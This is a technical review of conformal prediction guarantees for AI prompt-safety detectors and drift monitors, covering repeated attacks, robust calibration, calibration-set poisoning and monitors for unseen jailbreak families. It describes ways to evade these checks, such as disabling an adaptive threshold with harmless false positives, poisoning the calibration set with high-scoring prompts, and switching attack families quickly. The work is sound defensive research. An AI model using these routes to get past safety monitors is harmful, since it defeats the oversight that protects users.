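An operator can still get guarantees for a few groups defined in advance. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into cells and calibrate each one separately, which works because every cell can supply repeated observations. But guaranteeing coverage in every neighbourhood (all inputs within some distance of a given point) can be as hard as guaranteeing it for arbitrary groups. Barber and colleagues show that this happens with n examples when the inputs have at least 2n + 1 dimensions, so 768-dimensional embeddings have this problem for any data set of up to 383 examples.

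### Repeated attempts

A low miss rate per attempt offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The chance that at least one attack gets through is somewhat lower if the 5% miss rate is an average over calibration sets, because all the attempts face the same threshold. With 19 calibration attacks, the detector flags everything that scores at least as high as the lowest of them. At least one of 20 new attacks gets through exactly when the lowest of all 39 scores belongs to a new attack, which has a probability of 20/39, or 51%.

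If the attempts aren't independent, the chance that at least one succeeds can be anywhere from 5%, if they all succeed or fail together, to 100%, if every set of attempts contains exactly one success. Near-copies of one prompt are close to the 5% case. An adaptive attacker can use each failure to choose a better next attempt, so even the 5% chance for a single attempt no longer applies.

To keep the chance of at least one miss in 20 non-adaptive attempts below 5%, without assuming the attempts are independent, the operator needs a miss rate of 0.25% per attempt. This takes at least 399 calibration attacks, or 1,197 for 95% confidence in that rate.

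Limiting the number of attempts may be easier. If the operator closes an account after three flagged prompts, an attacker whose attempts each have an independent 5% chance of success has a 14% chance of getting one through before the account closes, though they may open another account. The rule would also close the accounts of about 8% of benign users who send 100 prompts, assuming a 1% false-positive rate and independent false positives.

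### Calibrating on the worst allowed change

To bound the miss rate, robust conformal prediction assumes that the attacker starts from an ordinary attack and can change it only within a stated limit.

1. Define which changes the attacker can make.
2. For each of the m calibration attacks, compute a lower bound on the score after any allowed change.
3. Set the threshold from these bounds instead of from the scores themselves, by the same rule as for ordinary calibration on attacks.

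The lower bound for a new attack is exchangeable with the other lower bounds, so it falls below the threshold with probability at most β. If it is at or above the threshold, the detector flags the attack no matter which allowed change the attacker makes.

This guarantee requires a lower threshold, which produces more false positives. In the simulated population used earlier, harmful inputs score on average two standard deviations above benign ones. The table assumes a 5% miss target and an attacker who can lower every score by up to a fixed amount.

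| Largest reduction in score (standard deviations) | Misses if the threshold ignores it | Benign prompts flagged if the threshold allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 56% |
| 1 | 26% | 74% |
| 2 | 64% | 95% |

The second step is hard because an operator can't try every allowed change. Randomised smoothing gets around this by replacing the score with an average over many copies of the input, each with random noise added. Two inputs that are close together produce similar collections of noisy copies, so their average scores can't differ much. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and the attacker can move the input by at most a distance r. An average score p can then fall no lower than

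Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.25 and r = 0.125, a score of 0.90 cannot fall below 0.78, and a score of 0.50 cannot fall below 0.31.

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets*, tightened this bound with a method called CAS, which uses the whole distribution of noisy scores instead of only their average. An average of 0.5 can mean that every noisy copy scores 0.5, or that half score 0 and half score 1. In the second case, a small change to the input could turn many of the ones into zeros, and a bound based only on the average always has to allow for that. CAS gives a much tighter bound when the copies all score about the same.

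CAS kept coverage above its target when its developers attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. But they scored 10,000 noisy copies of each input, which would take a lot of computation for a detector that screens every prompt. The predictions also became less specific as the attacker was allowed larger changes. When the developers assumed that an attacker could have altered every calibration image, the method listed an average of 3.2 of the ten classes for changes of up to 0.12, and 7.3 for changes of up to 0.25.

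Another approach is to attack the calibration examples before calibrating on them. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) analyses what happens when the real attack is stronger or weaker than the one used for calibration. If the two strengths match, the ordinary guarantee applies. As they diverge, coverage moves gradually away from the target, so it stays within a chosen band for a range of attack strengths. In the simulated population, for example, a threshold calibrated for a reduction of 0.5 keeps the miss rate between 3% and 7% for actual reductions from 0.26 to 0.67.

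According to their theory, calibrating on a stronger attack moves this range upwards without widening it. In their image tests, which targeted 90% coverage, the range of attack strengths with coverage between 88% and 92% also widened. These tests used the same one-step attack for calibration and testing, so they don't show what happens when an attacker finds a more effective change of the same size.

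Qian and Xing also report that an earlier smoothing method lost its coverage on CIFAR-100 when the attacker could change every colour value by up to 8/255. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, such changes can move a 32-by-32 colour image by a distance of up to 1.7, about seven times the larger limit in the CAS test. A guarantee for small distances doesn't cover a change this large.

### Does rewording have a comparable limit?

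A picture with a little added noise still shows the same thing, so the distance between two images gives a rough idea of whether their content is the same. Text has no equally simple measure. Replacing one word can make a harmful request harmless, while a paraphrase may share few words with the original.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also derive bounds for binary data, where the attacker can add or delete a limited number of features. The nearest equivalent for a prompt is a limit on the number of changed words. Suppose the detector makes many copies of a prompt, deletes each word independently with probability q, and averages its score over the copies. If the attacker replaces k words, all k are deleted in a share qᵏ of the copies, and those copies have the same distribution as copies of the original prompt with the same k words deleted. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, therefore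 changes by at most 1 − qᵏ.

If the detector deletes 90% of the words, replacing one word changes the score by at most 0.10, replacing five by at most 0.41, and replacing 20 by at most 0.88. A full paraphrase could therefore receive almost any score. Even the one-word bound has a serious drawback, because the detector has to judge each copy from about a tenth of its words.

An operator could instead limit the distance between embeddings, but would then need to know how far a paraphrase can move an embedding. Testing a thousand paraphrases can't establish that limit, because an untested one could move the embedding farther.

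Attacks that only append text are easier to handle. If the attacker can add at most L words to a harmful request, the operator can score the full prompt and each version with 1 to L words removed from the end, then keep the highest of the L + 1 scores. One of these versions is the original request, so the attacked prompt scores at least as high as the request alone. A bound on misses for plain requests therefore still holds, unchanged. False positives rise, because benign prompts also receive the highest of L + 1 scores. This method would cover attacks like the reused suffix that hid requests from MTK, but only if the attacker can't also reword the request.

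### Firmer limits in network traffic

Someone attacking a computer network controls some features of the traffic, such as the number of packets they send, but not others, such as parts of the other machine's replies. Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, uses this distinction to test conformal methods on language models fine-tuned to classify network connections. The system returns every traffic type it can't rule out, and the true type should be among them 95% of the time.

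Li randomly altered the controllable features within a limit and compared three ways of calibrating on 300 connections. The first used unaltered traffic, the second reweighted that traffic by estimated likelihood ratios, and the third used traffic altered by the same random process as the test data. The table shows coverage on altered traffic.

| Data set | Unaltered calibration | Reweighted calibration | Matched calibration |
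|---|---|---|---|
| HIKARI-2021 | 84.9% | 89.6% | 94.6% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 39.0% | 38.6% | 95.0% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 9.0% | 50.6% | 96.7% |

With alterations of up to twice the size, reweighting gave coverage of 16%, 64% and 73% on three random samples of RT-IoT2022. Li attributes this to a lack of overlap between altered and unaltered traffic. Matched calibration avoids the problem because it generates new examples instead of reweighting old ones.

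Matched calibration restored coverage on all three data sets, but the predictions were useful only on HIKARI-2021, where the system ranked the true type first in 92% of cases and usually returned a single type. On CIC-IDS-2018, it ranked the true type first in only 32% of cases, so it returned 4.2 of the five possible types on average.

The guarantee for matched calibration assumes that the attacker also alters traffic at random. To test a stronger attacker, Li tried 20 alterations of each connection and kept the one for which the model rated the true type least likely. On CIC-IDS-2018, coverage with matched calibration fell to about 87% for one language model and to between 76% and 79% for another. When Li used a separate model to choose the alterations, coverage stayed close to its target.

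An operator may therefore benefit from hiding the detector's scores, but the attackers in Hu and Su's experiment did almost as well without seeing them.

Li's strongest guarantee comes from removing every feature the attacker can change and every feature computed from those. The remaining input is identical before and after the attack, so the score can't change, whatever the attacker knows. Methods such as CAS only limit how much the score can change.

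On RT-IoT2022, 180 attack attempts left this reduced input unchanged, whereas with all the features, the attack cut coverage to below 1%. The reduction lowered accuracy on unaltered traffic from above 99% to between 86% and 92%. Removing only the features that the attacker controls directly, while keeping those computed from them, lowered coverage under attack by 0.5 to 1 point. Li finds the computed features by making test alterations and checking which features change, so the procedure could miss some.

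People who write their own prompts control every word, so they can change any feature of the text. The closest parallel to a feature an attacker can't change is in an AI agent that reads text from outside sources. Someone who plants instructions in a web page can't change the user's request or the operator's list of approved recipients. If a rule uses only those two inputs to determine where an email may go, nothing on the page can affect the result. The page can still influence what the email says.

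### Tampering with the calibration set

A threshold set from few examples may depend on only one of them. With 19 benign prompts and a 5% target, the threshold is the highest score, so one planted prompt with a very high score would raise it so far that the detector missed almost every attack. The bound on false positives would still hold, because the detector would flag fewer benign prompts.

Replacing the highest-scoring benign prompt with an ordinary one has the opposite effect. The second-highest original score becomes the threshold, and the average false-positive rate doubles to 10%. To protect the false-positive rate against t altered prompts, the operator can move the threshold up by t ranks. At a 5% target, this requires at least 20(t + 1) − 1 benign prompts, which is 39 for one altered prompt and 119 for five. However, raising the threshold makes the classifier miss more attacks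 and does not protect against planted high scores.

Zargarbashi and colleagues compute worst-case thresholds of this kind for altered images and labels. On CIFAR-10, changing one calibration label cut coverage with the ordinary threshold from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two cut it to 85.9%. The corrected threshold kept coverage at about 90%. Without any tampering, allowing for one changed label raised the average number of classes listed from 1.41 to 1.58, and allowing for two raised it to 1.62.

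Scholten and Günnemann (2024), in *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning*, divide the calibration set into groups, calibrate each group separately and combine the results by vote, so a planted example affects only its own group. With 1,000 calibration images in 22 groups, they could prove for over 93% of predictions that tampering with up to four examples would not remove any class from the prediction set. For over 87% of predictions, they could prove that tampering with up to 15 examples would not add a class.

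This method needs far more data than most small detectors have. At a 5% target, each group needs at least 19 benign prompts, plus one for every prompt the attacker might delete. Twenty-two groups therefore need at least 418 prompts. An operator with 60 prompts could form three groups of 20, and two clean groups could outvote a corrupted one if they agreed.

The vote can also raise the false-positive rate even when nobody has tampered with the data. Scholten and Günnemann set the required number of votes as if the groups voted independently, although they all judge the same input. With 22 groups of 19 prompts and a 5% target, their rule flags a prompt if at least four groups vote to flag it. The average false-positive rate is then about 9%, calculated from the beta distribution for each group's threshold. With three groups of 20, the rule requires two votes and the average rate is 4%. In Scholten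 and Günnemann's own test, where the groups averaged about 45 images, coverage was 90.2% for a 90% target.

Calibrating on unlabelled traffic is risky because anyone who sends prompts can add to the calibration set. If the threshold flags the top 1% of a sample, an attacker can fill that 1% with planted prompts that score very high, and the threshold will then flag none of the others. Taking at most one prompt from each account makes this harder. The operator can also read the prompts that determine the threshold. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% target, only ten score at or above the threshold, unless there are ties.

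## Can monitoring show that the guarantee has lapsed?

Monitoring can show that incoming prompts no longer score like the calibration prompts, but the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the guarantee still holds. A monitor can need hundreds of prompts to detect a small change, and it may never detect attacks that score like ordinary prompts. It can also raise false alarms if it relies on a small calibration set.

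### Betting against the p-values

A monitor raises an alarm about the traffic as a whole, rather than flagging single prompts as a detector does. One kind of monitor tracks the conformal p-values of incoming prompts. As long as the traffic matches the calibration set, these p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, apart from rounding and ties. A run of small p-values suggests that the traffic no longer matches the calibration set.

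A conformal test martingale measures this evidence with a betting game, an idea that *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) traces to a 2003 paper by Vovk and colleagues. The monitor starts with a capital of 1 and, after each prompt, multiplies it by a function f of that prompt's p-value. The operator may change f over time but must fix it before seeing the next p-value. The function must also average 1 over evenly spread p-values, so the capital grows on average only if the p-values are not evenly spread.

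One such function is f(p) = 0.5/√p. It multiplies the capital by 5 for a p-value of 0.01, leaves it unchanged for 0.25 and halves it for 1. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise the capital from 1 to 125.

Ville's inequality limits how often luck alone can produce such growth:

P(the capital ever reaches C) ≤ 1/C

To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its capital reaches C. The game is fair, so the expected capital stays at 1. If more than a fraction 1/C of runs reached C, those runs alone would push the average above 1. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) gives the example of an alarm set at a capital of 100, which has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely.

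The monitor is slow to raise an alarm after a quiet period. With the function above, its capital typically shrinks by about 18% per ordinary prompt, so after 100 of them it is around four billionths of its starting value, and the monitor has to recover that loss before it can raise an alarm. Monitors for sudden changes therefore add capital as they run. The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, for example, adds one unit before every bet. Ville's bound then no longer limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole run, and a false alarm becomes more likely the longer the monitor runs.

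### Why a small calibration set breaks the bound

Ville's inequality requires each bet to be fair given everything that came before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* meets this requirement by ranking each new score among all earlier ones. But a deployed detector usually compares every prompt with the same calibration set. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* points out that this makes the p-values dependent, because an unlucky calibration set affects all of them.

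Suppose an operator has 19 benign calibration prompts. A new benign prompt outscores all of them 5% of the time on average, so a fair bet could triple the capital when this happens and multiply it by 0.895 otherwise. Raising an alarm when the capital reaches 100 times its starting value gives a nominal false-alarm chance of 1%. If the operator drew an unlucky calibration set and the true rate is 15%, the capital grows by about 7% per prompt and typically triggers the alarm after about 66 prompts, even though the traffic has not changed since calibration. By the beta distribution, 16% of calibration sets have a true rate above 9.2%, which is enough for the capital to grow without limit and eventually cause a false alarm.

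Such an alarm could still be useful, since the detector does flag 15% of benign prompts. But an operator who looked for a change in traffic wouldn't find one.

The problem also appears in real data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a betting monitor on streams of attack prompts. Its nominal false-alarm limit was 5%, but it raised alarms on 18.4% of the streams that hadn't changed. Adding a safety margin to every p-value removed all these false alarms. For a single calibration set of n prompts, the margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the chance that it is too small. With 50 prompts and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.19, which raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.02 to 0.21 and makes the monitor very slow to detect a change. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) constructs less conservative corrections.

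An operator who learns the true labels can instead keep adding cases to the calibration set. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) proves that the p-values of ordinary cases are then independent if the data are exchangeable. Reweighting can destroy this independence. *WATCH* (2025), which monitors deployed models with reweighted p-values, constructs a case where each p-value is uniformly distributed on its own, but the capital tends to grow and Ville's bound fails.

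### Noticing an unknown attack family

Qian and colleagues developed two monitors to find out whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a family the operator already knows. The first, Persist-3, works as follows:

1. Compute a separate p-value for each new prompt against every known family. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from the family's average hidden state, after compression to at most 32 dimensions.
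2. For each family, average −ln p over the last ten prompts.
3. Take the lowest of these averages, which belongs to the family that best explains the recent prompts.
4. Raise an alarm if this lowest average reaches a set level three times in a row.

Taking the lowest average prevents alarms about familiar attacks. A prompt from one known family usually has tiny p-values against the other families, so a monitor that raised an alarm at any small p-value would do so constantly.

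In the main test, the alarm level was 2.556, which corresponds to a typical p-value of 7.8% against the best-fitting family. Since −ln p can't exceed ln(m + 1) for a family with m calibration attacks, an alarm is possible only if every known family has at least 12 calibration attacks. A single family with 11 would keep the lowest average below 2.556 and prevent an alarm, whatever the new prompts looked like.

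The second monitor, SR-DKW, adds the safety margin to the p-values and takes the largest across families at each prompt. It then accumulates evidence over the whole stream with the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure.

Qian and colleagues used eleven attack families and four chat models, leaving out one family at a time. The streams used to test detection each contained 1,000 attacks and switched to the unseen family halfway through. They set the alarm levels using only known families, allowing alarms on at most 1% of unchanged validation streams and 5% of those that switched between known families. Persist-3 detected the unseen family in 45.8% of streams and SR-DKW in 64.8%, and neither raised an alarm on any of 1,835 unchanged test streams. SR-DKW's detection rate fell to 37.7% when it used only the last ten prompts. The 45.8% and 64.8% rates are averages over families that differed greatly, and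 Persist-3 rarely detected families that resembled a known one.

A long memory also lets false alarms build up. In a follow-up test with fixed alarm levels, Qian and colleagues lengthened the unchanged streams from 40 to 1,000 prompts. The share of these streams with a false alarm rose from zero to 14.8% for SR-DKW and from 0.05% to 1.0% for Persist-3.

They also replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2 to see what the monitors would add to an existing detector. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt in the stream to a stricter review, which they assumed would stop all harmful replies. The table shows the share of originally successful attacks that each combination stopped. Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier that judges each prompt separately.

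| Detector | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

The gains of 7 to 10 percentage points came with more escalations, and only five to eight of every 100 additional prompts escalated were successful attacks. That is close to the 5.9% rate among all prompts in these streams. Much of the gain may therefore come simply from escalating more prompts. Qian and colleagues didn't compare their monitors with another rule that escalates equally often.

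The theory assumes that the prompts are independent draws from one family at a time and that the operator fixes all settings before the stream begins. Persist-3 needs 12 prompts from a new family before the previous family stops affecting its decision. When the stream alternated between known and unseen families every 12 prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm in 45% of the unseen segments. The rate fell to 8% when the stream alternated every three prompts, although 61% of streams still set off an alarm in at least one unseen segment. Neither the theory nor these tests cover an attacker who watches the monitor and reacts to it.

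The streams also contained no benign prompts. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, ten attacks arrive among about 10,000 prompts, so the operator would first have to separate the attacks from the rest. Any benign prompts left in the stream could look unlike every known attack family and set off the alarm.

### Comparing recent scores with old ones

Leong monitored ordinary traffic for changes, using the four classifiers from the reweighting test. The monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic, the largest difference between the shares of old and recent scores that lie below any one value.

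Each stream began with 500 benign prompts, followed by 300 from one of five other collections, most of them harmful. The collections included paraphrased harmful requests, public jailbreaks and requests that mix languages. Leong set the alarm level from 50 streams without a change, then ran every combination of classifier, collection and window size 20 times, for 800 runs in all.

In 86.8% of runs, the alarm went off only after the change and did not go off on a matching stream without a change. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every changed stream, so all the other runs failed because of false alarms. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Across both windows, it ranged from 23.5 prompts for one small classifier on public jailbreaks to 93.9 for Llama Guard on requests that mix languages.

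This was an easy test, because the traffic went from entirely benign to mostly harmful at a single point. In a simulation where only part of the traffic changed, the KS monitor did not reach 80% detection until at least 20% of prompts came from the new source. A monitor that adds up small deviations over time (CUSUM) reached 80% detection when 4% of prompts came from the new source, after about 930 prompts. If attacks rose tenfold from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, they would still be below both thresholds.

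Ordinary variety in benign traffic can also set off the alarm. Leong tested one classifier on 3,768 benign prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% on uniform traffic to 23.4% on this mixture. Recalibrating the alarm on a representative sample brought the rate down to 2.6%. CUSUM gave contradictory results on mixed traffic, raising false alarms on nearly every stream in one run and on 6.6% of streams in another.

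The KS monitor can raise an alarm when the false-positive rate hasn't changed, because the scores may have shifted only in the middle of their range. It can also miss a change in the rate. If the rate triples from 1% to 3% and the rest of the distribution hardly moves, the KS statistic is only about 0.02. That is far below the alarm levels in one of Leong's experiments, which were 0.19 and 0.29, depending on the size of the reference sample.

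Counting flagged prompts is more direct. A detector with a true false positive rate of 1% flags about ten of 1,000 benign prompts, so 30 flags would be a clear sign of change. The count alone can't show whether the extra flags are attacks or false positives.

Leong also tried a betting monitor that starts a new game at every prompt and keeps the latest 50 running. It raised false alarms on at most 1% of unchanged streams, but Leong doesn't claim a proven bound on the false alarm rate, partly because every p-value uses the same reference scores. With 500 reference scores, three prompts with the smallest possible p-value are enough for an alarm. By the same formula, a monitor with only 19 reference scores would need 17 such prompts in a row.

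None of these monitors can reliably detect successful evasion. A prompt gets past a detector by scoring like a benign one, so many such prompts can leave the score distribution looking normal. In a small test by Leong with prompts that had evaded one classifier, the monitor on that classifier's scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. A second classifier that the attacker hasn't targeted may still give these prompts high scores, so a large disagreement between the two can warn of an attack. An attacker who can test prompts against both may be able to avoid this disagreement too.

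### Adjusting the threshold during use

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the error rate continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. In a detector, the method would flag a prompt if its p-value is at most a working level αₜ, which changes after every benign prompt:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the detector flagged the benign prompt and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. Each false positive makes the detector flag prompts less readily, and each correct pass makes it flag them slightly more readily.

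The next table shows seven benign prompts with a 5% target, a step size of 0.02 and 99 calibration prompts. A false positive lowers the working level by 0.019, and a correct pass raises it by 0.001.

| Prompt | Working level | p-value | Flagged? | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.40 | No | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.03 | Yes | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.032 | 0.04 | No | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.014 |
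| 5 | 0.014 | 0.30 | No | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.015 | 0.01 | Yes | −0.004 |
| 7 | −0.004 | 0.01 | No | −0.003 |

After the third false positive, the level is below 0.01, the smallest possible p-value, so the detector flags nothing until 14 benign prompts have passed. Any attack in that period gets through. Someone who can trigger false positives with harmless prompts could therefore disable the detector for a while.

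The long-run false-positive rate nevertheless stays close to its target for any sequence of prompts. If the working level falls below zero, the detector flags nothing, so the level rises again. If it goes above one, the detector flags everything, and the level falls with the next benign prompt. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the updates shows that the total excess of false positives over the target equals (α₁ − α_T₊₁)/γ after T benign prompts, where α₁ is the starting level. This gives

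|average false-positive rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

With a starting level of 5% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, the limit is 191/T, so guaranteeing an average within one percentage point of the target takes 19,100 benign prompts.

The bound doesn't require exchangeability or a minimum number of calibration prompts, but it applies only to the average rate over time. A detector that flags nothing for 95 prompts and everything for the next five has an average rate of 5%. Such swings are more likely with a small calibration set. With 19 calibration prompts, no p-value is below 5%, so in this example, after one false positive at the starting level, the detector flags nothing for the next 19 benign prompts.

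Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility. During the 2008 financial crisis, ordinary conformal intervals for the mortgage company Fannie Mae often missed the true value, while the adaptive ones stayed close to their 90% target. Their later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), presents a version that adjusts as the size of the shift changes, so the operator no longer needs to know that size in advance.

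### Who supplies the labels?

The method of Gibbs and Candès requires the correct answer after every prediction. A stock forecaster gets it automatically by observing the price, but the operator of a safety classifier isn't told whether a prompt was harmful.

Reviewing only the flagged prompts is nearly enough to estimate the false positive rate. The reviewer sees which flagged prompts were benign, and the operator can count every unflagged prompt as benign. This miscounts only the missed attacks, which make up 0.02% of all prompts if 0.1% are harmful prompts and the detector misses a fifth of those.

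Missed attacks are much harder to find. At those rates, only about one in 5,000 prompts that pass is an attack, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen prompts to find 20 attacks. Reading only the highest-scoring of these prompts would find attacks faster, but would overlook those that score like ordinary prompts. A detector that adjusts itself using only reviews of flagged prompts could therefore keep its false-positive rate on target while its miss rate rises unnoticed.

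Some recent methods are designed to need fewer labels. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) covers the case where the system receives the true label only if its prediction set contains it. The method allows the data to change adversarially, whereas earlier methods for such partial feedback assumed independent data from one distribution.

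*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the system receives no feedback on its own predictions. The system sends a small random share of prompts to a human or a stronger model instead of judging them itself. It uses the resulting labels to estimate how well each of several candidate thresholds would have done. If it sends 5% of prompts for labelling, each label counts 20 times to make up for the prompts without one.

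For a sequence of T prompts and M candidate thresholds, the method labels a share 1/T^(1/3) of the prompts. It guarantees that

expected coverage ≥ b − (2√(ln M) + 1) / T^(1/3)

where b is a level that the operator sets. With a million prompts and 32 thresholds, it needs about 10,000 labels, and coverage may fall short of b by up to 4.7 percentage points. With 8,584 prompts, the possible shortfall is 23 points. The guarantee allows an attacker to know the classifier and the algorithm, but the attacker has to choose the whole sequence in advance and can't react to the system's decisions.

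Skalse and colleagues tested this on a classifier that labels prompts as safe or as one of 13 kinds of harm. Its accuracy was 79% on plain prompts and 59% on adversarially reworded ones. Their method used the true labels for about 5% of prompts, while adaptive conformal inference used them for every prompt. To reach the same coverage, their method had to list somewhat more possible labels. On the reworded prompts, with b at 75% and 64 thresholds, it listed three labels on average, and the list included the true one 72% of the time if every prompt sent for labelling is counted as a failure.

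When attacks are rare, this bound, like others that cover all traffic, only loosely limits the share of attacks missed. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the 10,000 prompts labeled out of a million would include about ten attacks, too few to calibrate for a 5% miss rate.
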